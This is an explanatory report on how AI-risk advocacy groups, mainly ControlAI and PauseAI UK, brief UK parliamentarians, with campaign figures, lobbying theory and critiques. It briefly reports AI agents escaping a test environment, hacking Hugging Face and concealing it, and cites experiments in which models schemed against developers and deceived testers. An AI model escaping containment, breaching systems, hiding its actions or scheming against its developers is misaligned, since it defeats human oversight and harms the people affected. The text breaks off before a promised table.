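# Advocacy Groups' Briefings and Parliamentary Debate on the Risks of Advanced AI

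## How outside briefings reach a legislature

Members of a parliament have to speak and vote on far more subjects than they can study, and much of what they know about technical subjects comes from other people. A briefing is information that someone else prepares for a legislator. It can take the form of a meeting, a written note, material for a speech or the draft text of a law. Its source can be an impartial librarian, a campaigner who wants a particular bill, or anyone in between.

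Since late 2024, organisations worried about the risks of advanced AI have briefed members of the UK Parliament, and members have raised those risks in questions, debates, amendments and bills. The briefings are only one possible reason members did so. Ministers, the security services, journalists and the AI companies were talking about the same risks in the same years, and some members took an interest in AI before any campaigner met them.

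### The dispute over AI risk

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at practically every cognitive task. In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, Rough (2026) called it hypothetical and noted that people still disagree about whether it is possible or could be controlled. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. In a briefing for peers ahead of a debate on 8 January 2026, the House of Lords Library described a passive and an active route to it. In the passive route, people may stop overseeing a system properly because it is too opaque or too fast to follow, because they trust it too much, or because competition pushes them to automate. In the active route, the system may work against oversight, either because someone designed it to or because it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

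The best-known warning is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published in 2023. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and classed that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez's account of her work for the advocacy group ControlAI, lists the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the signatories. Parliamentarians sometimes objected that chief executives talk up AI to attract investors. She replied that Hinton had left Google to speak out, and that some company staff had been willing to forfeit millions of dollars in equity to do the same. This is a fair answer to the charge of bad faith, but it does not show that the signatories are right. The statement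 also gives no probability or date, so people with very different estimates of the risk could all sign it. Other specialists rejected the alarm in a 2023 open letter, organised by BCS, the UK professional body for computing, that called AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity.

At the start of 2026, the Lords Library reported that experts agreed existing systems could not undermine human control, though they differed on when, if ever, later ones would be able to. That summer, as Rough recounts, AI agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their testing environment, hacked the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal it. In November, the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, wrote to the Prime Minister that AI companies now use AI to build their next models. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) quotes the institute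 as calling it "highly uncertain" how far this goes.

In Britain the argument centres on Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election, which the party won. The manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's programme, repeated the commitment. No such law has followed. The Lords Library traced the delays up to December 2025, when the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said she was thinking about specific areas rather than one all-encompassing bill. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 has since given ministers the power to make regulations on AI safety, aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content, but Rough found in October 2026 that they had not used it.

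By December the government wanted international agreement before any domestic law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, warned that a UK law could cut the country off from the newest models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. Labour's manifesto promise is still useful to campaigners, because a Labour member will probably find it easier to ask ministers to keep it than to ask for something new.

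### Who supplies briefings

An advocacy group openly seeks a particular policy outcome. ControlAI, which wants a ban on developing superintelligence, offers legislators a 45-minute meeting and asks for their public support. A policy institute mainly produces research and recommendations, though it may also campaign. The Ada Lovelace Institute, for example, has recommended that UK law require testing of general-purpose AI before release and let regulators intervene when a model poses serious risks. An institute's subject can also be chosen by a client. The British government commissioned RAND, a US-based research organisation, to write about emergency planning for loss of control over AI.

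Professional bodies such as BCS represent people who work in a particular occupation. Companies brief members directly or through trade associations such as techUK, and several members and staff told García Martínez that technology firms often lobby them about AI's benefits. Company leaders also speak with the Prime Minister. In the days before he answered MPs' questions about AI on 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their own research, according to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

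A parliamentary library is a legislature's impartial research service for its own members. The House of Lords Library publishes a briefing on every major item of business in the chamber, as its *Research Briefings* page explains. It also handles thousands of enquiries a year, some of which require a custom briefing, according to UK Parliament's *The House of Lords Library*.

Impartial librarians also rely on outside sources. The Lords Library's January briefing included the proposals of ControlAI and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Rough linked to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive on the pace of AI development and to OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident. A member who reads only library briefings will therefore still meet the arguments of campaigners and companies, but a librarian will have chosen them and set other views beside them.

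### Why members rely on them

García Martínez, whose job depends on members needing briefings, found that MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, and that members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland usually have two to four. In *Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority*, the MP Charlotte Nichols (2026) explained that the authority (IPSA), which funds MPs' offices, bases the core staffing budget on a "notional" office of five full-time employees, and that many MPs employ more. García Martínez's estimate for MPs is therefore slightly low. IPSA's *Consultation on the framework for setting MPs' budgets* puts the 2026–27 staffing budget at £276,540 outside London and £296,080 in the London area, both 77% higher than in 2019–20 before adjusting for inflation.

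Money is only part of the difficulty. Nichols reported that most MPs underspend their budgets, and IPSA lets them put staffing money towards pooled research services. But an office of five usually cannot spare one person to follow AI, because the same few people must also deal with casework, the diary and whatever else comes before the House that week.

Peers have even less help. WriteToThem's *Writing to the House of Lords*, a guide for the public, notes that most of them have no office, and García Martínez met some with no dedicated staff. A peer without staff who wants to speak on AI can read alone, ask the library or accept outside help.

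### Occasions for using a briefing

The shortest occasion for using a briefing in the Lords is the oral question, which a peer puts to a minister at the start of business. The House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders and guide to the Proceedings* limits these questions to requests for information and rules out speeches, so a peer can use at most a fact or a sharp follow-up question from a briefing.

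A question for short debate allows more time for discussion. UK Parliament's *Questions for Short Debate* explains that one peer asks the question, others speak, and the government replies at the end. The debate lasts 60 or 90 minutes, according to UK Parliament. Slots have not always been hard to get. For years peers could enter a weekly ballot for a topical short debate. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 18th September 2025* (2025), which reproduces a day's proceedings, includes the admission that entries were generally low and that more than a quarter of the ballots drew no valid entry. A campaigner who found one willing peer and a topical question had a good chance of a debate.

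Backbenchers in the Commons, MPs who hold neither a ministerial nor an opposition front-bench post, can seek a Westminster Hall debate. These debates take place in the Commons' second chamber and last 30, 60 or 90 minutes, and the Speaker's Office allots the slots by ballot, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *What is a Westminster Hall debate?*. A minister has to respond, but there is no vote. UK Parliament's *Westminster Hall debates* lists the aims as raising awareness, "often as part of a wider campaign", seeking to influence policy and putting views on record. Backbench debates have the same aims. For these, a committee of backbenchers chooses among members' requests, the debate may take place in the main chamber, and a vote is possible but uncommon, according to UK Parliament's *Backbench Business debates*. In both kinds of debate, a member can usually get a minister's position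 into Hansard, the official record of what members say.

An amendment changes the text of a bill, so it needs exact legal wording, and anyone who supplies a draft saves the member considerable work. Clinks, a charity that advises voluntary organisations, reminds them that peers can also amend legislation in the House of Lords, where no party has a majority. Ministers also amend their own bills. In October 2026 the government proposed a new clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, as Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

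A private member's bill comes from a legislator who is not a minister. In the Commons, a lottery each session gives 20 MPs the right to introduce one, others can ask to introduce one in a ten-minute speech, and any MP may present a bill without debate. According to the Institute for Government's *Private members' bills*, members introduced 2,516 of these bills between 2010 and 2024, and 110 of them, or about 4%, became law. Only five of those began in the Lords. Opponents can keep speaking until the time for debate runs out, and the government can refuse to propose the motion that a bill needs if it involves new spending. Many sponsors expect their bills to fail and use them to press for a change in government policy. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister to back the Labour MP Alex Sobel's private member's bill to ban superintelligence, but the government declined, as Stan (2026)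 reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

Select committees, the cross-party groups that scrutinise government departments, invite outsiders to give evidence and then publish recommendations. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, including a lack of powers to access models and weak protection for whistleblowers. Committees list their witnesses and published submissions, so this evidence is much easier to trace than a private meeting.

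### Persuasion and subsidy

Political scientists disagree about how a briefing affects the legislator who receives it. On the persuasion account, a group tries to change a legislator's mind by sharing something the legislator does not know, such as what a policy would do or what voters think of it. Because the group has a motive to slant this information, the legislator has to decide how much to believe. If lobbying works this way, groups should spend their time on undecided legislators. David Austen-Smith and John Wright built a formal version of this account and concluded that groups lobby the least committed legislators hardest, visit weak allies to counter the other side, and leave firm supporters alone.

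Lobbyists in the US Congress mostly concentrate on legislators who already agree with them. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, tried to explain why. They argue that legislators must work to have any effect on policy, care about several issues at once, and never have enough time or staff. Lobbyists specialise, and can give a friendly office analysis, drafting and intelligence about other members' intentions. This help, which Hall and Deardorff call a legislative subsidy, lets the office do more towards a goal it already had, without anyone having to change their opinion.

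In a simplified version of Hall and Deardorff's model, an office divides *E* hours between the group's issue, *A*, and everything else, *O*, so *A* + *O* = *E*. If a group supplies material for a speech that the member had already decided to give, and this saves *g* hours, the constraint becomes *A* + *O* = *E* + *g*. The office can spend the saved time on anything, but under their assumption about preferences, it divides the extra hours in the same proportions as the old ones. Suppose two offices have 100 hours a week each, and the group saves each of them four hours. The office that was spending 5 hours on AI adds 12 minutes to that work, and the office that was spending 40 hours adds 96 minutes, so the group gets eight times as much from helping its keener ally.

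Hall and Deardorff think lobbying usually works more like a matching grant, because a draft amendment achieves nothing until the member's own staff take it up. If every hour the office spends on the issue attracts *m* hours of help, and *A* now counts the helpers' hours as well, the line becomes *A*/(1 + *m*) + *O* = *E*. Each hour of work on the issue now takes less of the office's own time, while other work takes as much as before, so the office shifts towards the issue. It may spend more or less time on its other causes, depending on how willing the member is to trade one for another.

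They therefore predict that groups will lobby allies, especially the most committed ones and those with the most effective offices, such as committee chairs. They expect groups to seldom approach uncommitted legislators and to avoid opponents. They also predict that legislators will give access to groups that have no votes or campaign money to offer, because those groups can still provide research and labour. This access is hard to explain with theories that treat lobbying as a trade, and most organisations that brief legislators on AI risk are groups of this kind.

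The theory leaves some room for persuasion, which Hall and Deardorff expect when a legislator's preference is weak, a public vote is likely and the result is in doubt. Few British debates on AI meet all three conditions, since most end without a vote. But the theory also assumes that a group can find legislators who already share its aim. There may be few of them on a subject as new as superintelligence, so a group might have to persuade members before it has anyone to subsidise. Hall and Miler have since applied the subsidy model to legislators' attempts to hold government agencies to account, which is closer than lawmaking to what British backbenchers do in a debate.

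Persuasion and subsidy can produce the same speech. A peer who quotes a group's figures may have changed her mind after a meeting, or she may have held the view for years and found the figures useful. Telling the two apart requires evidence of her earlier views, such as past speeches, or an experiment that randomly assigns briefings. Subsidy is still a form of influence, since without the help she might have given a weaker speech or none. Hall and Deardorff point out that studies comparing lobbying contacts with votes will miss much of this effect. They also think it harms democracy, because causes that can pay for research get more of the legislature's effort, even though no member does anything improper.

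### Access, uptake and outcome

Claims that a group has "influence" can mean three things. Access means that a legislator met the group or received its material. Uptake means that a speech, question, amendment or report visibly uses a briefing's claims, wording or requests. An outcome is a change in law or government policy. García Martínez briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025 (access), and one in three of them publicly supported ControlAI's campaign (uptake), but these figures don't measure whether policy changed.

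A briefing can contribute to a change in the law even if the bill it supports fails. In 2018 a single MP's objection stopped a private member's bill against upskirting, the taking of photographs under someone's clothing without consent, but the government then introduced its own legislation.

Outcomes are also the hardest to credit to anyone, because a government can have many reasons for passing a law. Labour promised binding rules in June 2024, months before García Martínez began her meetings. If ministers keep that promise, the law alone will not be evidence that the briefings worked.

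## ControlAI's meetings with British legislators, 2024 to 2026

ControlAI's staff have published unusually detailed accounts of how they approach British legislators, what they tell them and how many agree to support the campaign. Nearly all the figures come from ControlAI or people close to it, but its list of supporters is public, so outsiders can check part of the record.

### Origins and aim

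According to ControlAI's *About Us* page, the group is a non-profit that drafts legislation, makes videos, runs campaigns and tries to influence policymakers. It grew out of Conjecture, a London company that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded in 2022 to research how to make AI systems do what people intend. Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI and is its chief executive. Alfour devised the group's current strategy, the Direct Institutional Plan.

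In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) recalls that ControlAI started with short campaigns, partly to attract funding. It campaigned around the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, on the EU's AI Act and on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people. It then tried more traditional policy work on superintelligence, but Alfour found it hard to tell how much the group had contributed to anything that followed. When it asked individual legislators for their public support, it could at least count how many agreed.

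ControlAI seeks an international ban on developing superintelligence. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate that about $50 million a year would give the group a concrete chance of securing one within a few years.

Alfour thinks most legislators have never heard of superintelligence or the warnings about it. In his experience, getting them to care is the easiest step, since they want to stay alive like everyone else. He finds it harder to get their attention and to think of something each of them can do. ControlAI had few committed allies to turn to, so it mostly wrote to strangers.

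### From cold contact to parliamentary action

ControlAI's campaign has five steps: cold contact, briefing, sign-up, public statement and parliamentary action. The list comes from an assessment that lgonza, a member of the activist group Torchbearer Community, published with a co-author in May 2026.

At first, García Martínez looked for legislators who had already shown an interest in AI. This was slow and reached few people, so she began writing to members with no known interest. More of them agreed to meet than she had expected. She followed up repeatedly with those who did not answer, and at the end of each meeting she tried to ask which colleague she should see next. ControlAI also gives the public an online tool for writing to their representatives. Its British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates produced 5 to 10 supporters directly.

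Two members of staff usually attend a briefing. Beforehand, García Martínez looks up the parliamentarian's past contributions in Hansard. She found that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots such as ChatGPT. She therefore begins with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI and hands over a list of its signatories, because she thinks the claim carries more weight from them than from her.

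She then explains that developers train an AI system on large amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and that they understand little of how the result works. To show that this can go wrong, she cites experiments in which models schemed against their developers' intentions. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, ran the experiments. She also brings press cuttings and a YouGov poll that ControlAI helped run, in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release.

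She argues for regulation mainly by comparing AI with other industries. Engineers have to show that a bridge will hold before anyone drives over it, and companies have to test a drug before they sell it, so she says AI developers should have to demonstrate safety too. She acknowledges that a sceptic can reply that AI is not enough like bridges or drugs. The comparison also fits licensing better than a ban, since regulators routinely approve new bridges and drugs. To justify a ban, ControlAI must also argue that nobody could show a superintelligent system to be safe.

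At the end of the meeting, the staff ask the member to support a four-sentence statement, published in full on ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* page. The first sentence says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and chief executives have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The second says that specialised AI benefits science, medicine and the economy, and the third warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The last calls on the UK to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

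ControlAI then encourages supporters to speak publicly and act in Parliament, and offers to advise them on debates and amendments. This part of the campaign is closer to the legislative subsidy that Hall and Deardorff describe, because the member has already taken a side and now needs material. Its results include two House of Lords debates in January 2026 and an amendment on shutting down dangerous AI systems.

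### What the staff learned

When ControlAI first showed the statement to several MPs and staffers, all of them warned that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". García Martínez admits in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she sometimes believed them. The group kept the word, and more than 100 parliamentarians have since signed. She concludes that campaigners should not give up a central message because a handful of people advise against it.

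The advisers were wrong that nobody would sign. It is unclear whether the word "extinction" put some members off, because ControlAI did not offer a milder version to a comparable group. The wording may also have made signing easier, since the sentence containing "extinction" reports what other people have said, and a member can agree with it without personally predicting anything. García Martínez described supporters as having "acknowledged the concern", which is about all the text commits them to.

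García Martínez had expected Labour and Conservative members to react differently, but party mattered less than background. Meetings went differently with people who had studied computer science, worked on a related bill or campaigned on another problem that needs many countries to cooperate, such as climate change. One parliamentarian assured her that if a company's AI became too dangerous, the company's board would stop it. Another interrupted to ask what they were supposed to do about it, and she has since tried to bring up practical steps earlier.

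She also attributes the growing interest partly to causes other than her own work. Deepfakes, especially sexualised images, led some members to ask whether existing law was adequate, and AI was advancing fast enough for people to notice it in daily life.

### Counting meetings and supporters

Accounts differ on when the campaign began. García Martínez writes that in September 2024 she and her colleagues started briefing parliamentarians and asking them to support the statement, and that they did so systematically from November. ControlAI's summary of its British work also gives November, while lgonza gives December. The most likely explanation is that a few early meetings came before the main effort.

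About three of ControlAI's 9 to 15 staff have worked with British legislators as advisers. By February 2026, García Martínez had held more than 150 meetings. Of these, 140 were introductory, including 14 with staff alone. MPs made up 42% of the sample, peers 35% and members of the devolved legislatures 22%. By May the group had held more than 160 meetings in Britain. ControlAI's website *Superintelligent AI* reports more than 400 legislators briefed by August 2026, but that total also covers the United States, Canada and Germany.

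On 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 supporters, of whom 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI's public list that month named 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 members of devolved legislatures, which is five short of the total. They came from all the main parties except Reform UK, and included Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary.

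García Martínez describes slow growth to about 10 supporters, steady growth to 40 or 50, and then a faster phase in which supporters introduced their colleagues. The 2025 totals fit this account. If one in three of the 70 or so people she had briefed by mid-May 2025 signed, the campaign had roughly 25 supporters then. It passed 100 in early December, a gain of about 11 a month. Miotti said at the time that "more are joining every week", according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. Growth then slowed to about five a month, with the total reaching 112 in late February and 125 in early May. The members who were easiest to recruit may already have signed by then, or the staff may have spent more time on debates and amendments.

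ControlAI also reports that about 48.5% of the legislators it meets go on to sign. This figure excludes people who already supported the campaign and anyone who signed, by email or in person, before the meeting started. Both exclusions are sensible, since those people did not need the briefing. But the figure does not cover members who ignored or declined the invitation, and a member who gives up 45 minutes to hear about AI risk is probably more open to the argument than one who does not.

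The 48.5% conversion rate is also hard to reconcile with lgonza's claim that the 125 signatures came from the 160 or so meetings. If each meeting was with one new legislator, that rate would yield about 78 signatures. The other 47 would have come from people who signed without a briefing, perhaps because a colleague had signed or a constituent had written. That would support García Martínez's account of how the campaign spread, but it would mean that the briefings directly produced fewer than two thirds of the supporters.

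### The comparison with eight other campaigns

To judge ControlAI's recruitment of 125 supporters in 16 months, lgonza and the co-author compared it with that of eight other British campaigns. They concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient, and that more funding for ControlAI would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

The authors declare a conflict of interest. Torchbearer Community collaborates with ControlAI, some ControlAI staff founded it and belong to it, and the group could comment on the draft before publication. The figures for ControlAI come from its own report, its website and conversations with its staff. This does not make the comparison wrong, and the authors published enough numbers for readers to redo it.

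| Campaign and starting year | Supporters | Period | What supporters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, 2024 | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | Backed a statement calling for AI regulation |
| Zero Hour, 2020 | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5.5 years | Backed a climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge, 2011 | 87 MPs | About 12 months | Backed a referendum on EU membership |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, 2005 | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | Signed a Commons motion for a climate law |
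| Conservative Environment Network, 2010 | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | Joined a group with broad environmental principles |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, 2022 | About 50 documented signatories | About 3 years | Signed open letters against net zero policies |
| Results UK, 1986 | More than 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | Joined cross-party groups on development |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign, 2025 | 1,152 local councillors | About 2 months | Signed an online pledge |
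| Greenpeace's Climate Vote, 2023 | 223,737 voters | About 12 months | Pledged to vote with the climate in mind |

Several of these are poor comparisons. Greenpeace recruited voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign recruited councillors. The Net Zero Scrutiny Group consisted of MPs organising one another. The Conservative Environment Network and Results UK have built up membership over decades, so their annual averages are little guide to how fast a new campaign can grow. The remaining comparisons are Zero Hour, the People's Pledge and the Big Ask.

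How ControlAI compares with these three campaigns depends heavily on who counts as a parliamentarian. It gained 125 supporters, or about 94 a year, compared with 87 a year for the People's Pledge and 45 for Zero Hour. But the People's Pledge counted only MPs, while ControlAI's total includes peers and members of three devolved legislatures. ControlAI recruited about 35 MPs a year, the same as Zero Hour and far fewer than the People's Pledge or the Big Ask, which averaged 118. If ControlAI's campaign began in September 2024, its overall rate was 75 supporters a year rather than 94.

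The figures do not show whether ControlAI or Zero Hour campaigned more efficiently. ControlAI gained about 31 supporters a year for each of its three parliamentary advisers. Zero Hour had one or two people doing this work, so its figure is between 23 and 45. It also had the backing of more than 75,000 registered supporters.

The paper rates ControlAI's request as a "high" commitment and the People's Pledge as "moderate", but these ratings seem reversed. A Conservative who backed a referendum in 2011 was likely to clash with the party leadership, and 81 of them defied it in a vote that October. ControlAI asks members to say that the government should keep a promise from its own manifesto. This still asks more of members than the Commons motion behind the Big Ask, which they could sign with almost no effort or risk.

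ControlAI started with fewer advantages than the other campaigns. It had no contacts in Parliament, no famous backers and a cause few legislators had heard of. By contrast, Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch, and a poll had already found 61% public support for a referendum. Recruiting 125 legislators from ControlAI's starting position is impressive, even if the comparison does not show that it did so faster than anyone else.

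The paper acknowledges that signatures do not amount to policy. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act 2008, while ControlAI's work has not led to a law. The paper also concedes that some supporters might have reached similar views without a briefing, but it still credits ControlAI as the major contributor, on the grounds that legislators in no other country have spoken out this strongly about extinction. However, Britain also hosted the Bletchley summit, has a government institute that tests advanced models, and elected a party that had promised to regulate them. Any of these could have made British legislators more willing to listen.

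### What supporters have agreed to

The statement does not mention a ban, so people who only want companies to test their models before release could sign it alongside people who want to stop superintelligence altogether. ControlAI wanted more than the statement asks for from the start. Miotti has pointed out that in October 2024 he published a policy plan to prevent the development of superintelligence. García Martínez writes that she and her colleagues moved on to arguing for prohibition as parliamentarians came to understand the issue. In its German campaign, the group now asks for prohibition at the outset. Its *Campaign Statement* for Germany calls for an international regime to prohibit superintelligence, though a line left over from the Canadian version says that Canada should negotiate it.

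Campaigns often start with a modest request and raise it later, and ControlAI does not hide its aim. But because the first request was modest, the 125 supporters can't be counted as votes for a ban. A better measure is the September 2026 letter in which, as Stan reported, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister to support a ban. Even if all of them had also signed the statement, they would be only about three quarters of its supporters at Westminster.

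*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) presents Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, as leading the campaign, but her priorities differ from ControlAI's. She told Ahmed that AI companies were racing towards a technology they admit could threaten humanity's existence, and that global regulation had to be the goal. Her description of success, however, began with serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities. She then asked for official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, "with guardrails put in place", though guardrails would fall considerably short of a ban.

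A member who signs may also do nothing else. In February 2026 a reader commenting on Alfour's essay picked five MPs from the list at random and searched for what they had said about AI. One, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, the reader found either nothing or remarks on topics such as deepfakes and the environmental impact of data centres. Five is a very small sample, but ControlAI's own numbers are consistent with this result. By May, lgonza had counted 20 public statements on extinction risk that came out of the briefings, so at most about one supporter in six had made one.

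### Critics and replies

The same reader counted 35 MPs among the 112 supporters at the time and doubted that this was much of an achievement in a House of 650. In the same month, 33 MPs had signed a motion calling for restrictions on AI chatbots, which the reader took as a sign that a fair number of MPs dislike AI and will sign texts critical of it fairly readily. Alfour replied that he had meant only that more than 100 politicians had listened to talk of extinction and superintelligence, after policy experts had told ControlAI that they would not.

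He was right about that. But in his essay he also accuses other AI safety organisations of avoiding the subject and finding clever reasons to work on something else, and he presents ControlAI's method as the one that works. As the reader pointed out, the signatures cannot establish this, because they do not show what the same money would have achieved if spent on, say, better testing of AI models.

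Another commenter suggested that information may be enough to get legislators to take "fake" political actions, such as signing a vague statement, but that they must accept the whole argument before they take "real" ones, such as passing a law that costs companies a lot of money. Alfour answered that he wants a sequence of public actions, each harder and more important than the one before. The campaign's five steps are ordered this way, and so far it has reached debates and amendments.

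A commenter on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* argued that ControlAI treats a conflict of interests as a lack of information, because companies that expect to profit from superintelligence will fight a ban however well informed legislators are. Miotti says his estimate allows for heavier lobbying by AI companies. He also expects each new adviser to do at least as well as the first ones, since newcomers inherit a tested pitch and a list of existing supporters. The slower recruitment in Britain in early 2026 is some evidence against this, though it covers only five months.

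Other critics question the group's honesty. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called its deepfakes campaign misleading. He argued that the group exaggerated the harm with selective statistics and suspected its real motive was to slow AI down. Alfour denied this and complained that Habryka had never made the case in any detail. When similar accusations came up later, Miotti listed articles, interviews and testimony since 2023 in which he and his colleagues had spoken openly about extinction, and asked for specific examples of deception.

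ControlAI's X account had displayed a picture of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, with a quotation giving AI a one in four chance of causing human extinction. According to the forum post *They often do things of the form “leaving out info, knowing this has misleading effects”*, Amodei had put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%. The quotation used only the top of his range and replaced catastrophe with extinction. Such a misquotation would be a serious fault in a briefing, because García Martínez relies on the authority of the people she quotes, and few of the legislators she meets know enough about AI to notice a mistake.

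## PauseAI UK and the Commons debate on AI safety, December 2025

On 10 December 2025, MPs debated AI safety for 90 minutes in Westminster Hall. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened the debate. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), he thanked Joseph Miller and Jonathan Bostock of the advocacy group PauseAI for helping him prepare, and encouraged all MPs to read the briefing the group had sent them. The debate is therefore a good test of how much one group's briefing can influence what MPs discuss.

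### Volunteers, constituents and protest

PauseAI UK belongs to an international network that wants governments to agree to pause development of the most powerful AI systems until there is clear consensus that people can build and govern them safely. In PauseAI's *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI*, Miller, the British group's director, denies wanting Britain to pause alone. The pause would not apply to specialised systems, such as those for medical diagnosis.

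ControlAI relies mainly on private meetings between its staff and legislators, while PauseAI UK wants constituents to do much of the lobbying. In *One Year of PauseAI UK*, Miller (2026) imagines 20 volunteers in every constituency who email their MP and attend meetings together. But in the comments, he estimated that about 20 people give more than three hours a month behind the scenes and that perhaps 100 take part fairly reliably when asked, which is one for every six or seven constituencies.

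*Possible mistake EAs are making*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is a constituent's account of a later PauseAI UK campaign for a law making AI companies liable for damage their models cause. The writer had never contacted an MP before. PauseAI UK supplied a draft email, a policy briefing and advice on how meetings with MPs usually go. Three constituents from Oxford expected about 10 minutes with their MP and got 45, and the MP later signed the campaign's letter. MPs have a reason to see constituents that does not apply to lobbyists. Peers have no constituents, so this method works only on elected members.

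The group also organises protests. In February 2026 it marched past AI companies' offices in London with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms. Miller counted around 300 people but calls the figure highly uncertain.

### The letter to Google DeepMind

PauseAI UK's volunteers had already emailed their MPs in 2025 to ask them to sign a letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), published on 29 August, has 63 signatories: 14 MPs, 22 members of the House of Lords and 27 members of the devolved legislatures.

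The letter concerned promises that Google and other companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Under the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, they agreed to assess their most advanced models before release and to explain whether and how outsiders such as governments took part in the testing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short one 22 days later and added a 17-page document on specific evaluations on 28 April, according to TIME magazine. That document mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

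PauseAI UK and the signatories called this "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for future safety reports, and to say who tests each model and when. PauseAI also protested outside the company's London office over the same promises. It was the group's biggest protest at the time, according to PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest*.

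Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models were rigorously checked, including by the AI Security Institute. It also told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's release, and named three other testers. Google had earlier excused the missing report by calling the March version "experimental", although it had given that version to all its free users within days.

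The complaint about disclosure was strong, because Google gave these details only after journalists pressed it. The complaint about testing was weaker, since Google had promised to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background note for the letter, makes much the same distinction, accusing Google of breaking the "spirit" of the promise on testing and of explicitly violating the one on disclosure. But the letter says that only a minimal report appeared "a month later" and leaves out the 17-page addition, which the note mentions only for its reference to outside testers. A politician who relied on either document would have thought Google had published less than it had.

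Other companies had similar lapses. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Meta's safety document for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's, and TIME noted that xAI had published none for Grok 4. Miller told TIME that he picked Google because DeepMind is based in London.

He also points out that Google gave the institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release. The letter may have contributed, but Google could have been planning this anyway, and Miller offers no evidence either way. The letter more clearly helped reveal that the institute had received the earlier model late. PauseAI UK has since used that delay to argue that voluntary testing is inadequate.

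### What the MPs talked about

Miller writes that PauseAI UK proposed the December debate, sent a memo to all MPs beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. MPs also had an impartial source in the House of Commons Library's *Debate Pack* paper on the debate, dated the day before.

Mohamed spoke for 24 minutes, including interruptions. He defined AI safety as the possibility that AI could directly harm or kill people, through weapons, cyber-attacks, biological threats or escape from human control. He quoted Hinton, Bengio and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and described AI systems that had deceived people in tests and games. He also talked about chatbots and psychosis, data centres' electricity use, job losses and scams, most of which fall outside his definition. He ended by asking for an AI bill and perhaps a select committee on AI, but did not ask for a pause.

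Some of this breadth may have come from PauseAI. Its background note for the August letter highlights two risks, economic displacement and human extinction, and Miller thinks worrying about jobs can lead people to worry about extinction. Other parts of the speech probably came from elsewhere. Mohamed praised the European Union, California and New York for their AI laws. *Simple summary of AI Safety laws*, PauseAI UK's briefing for British politicians, covers the same three jurisdictions but deals mainly with safety protocols and incident reports for the most advanced models, whereas Mohamed credited New York with bias audits of automated decisions. He had also thanked a colleague and the writer of a book on superintelligence for their help.

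The other backbenchers had about three minutes each. The table lists everyone who made a speech before the minister replied.

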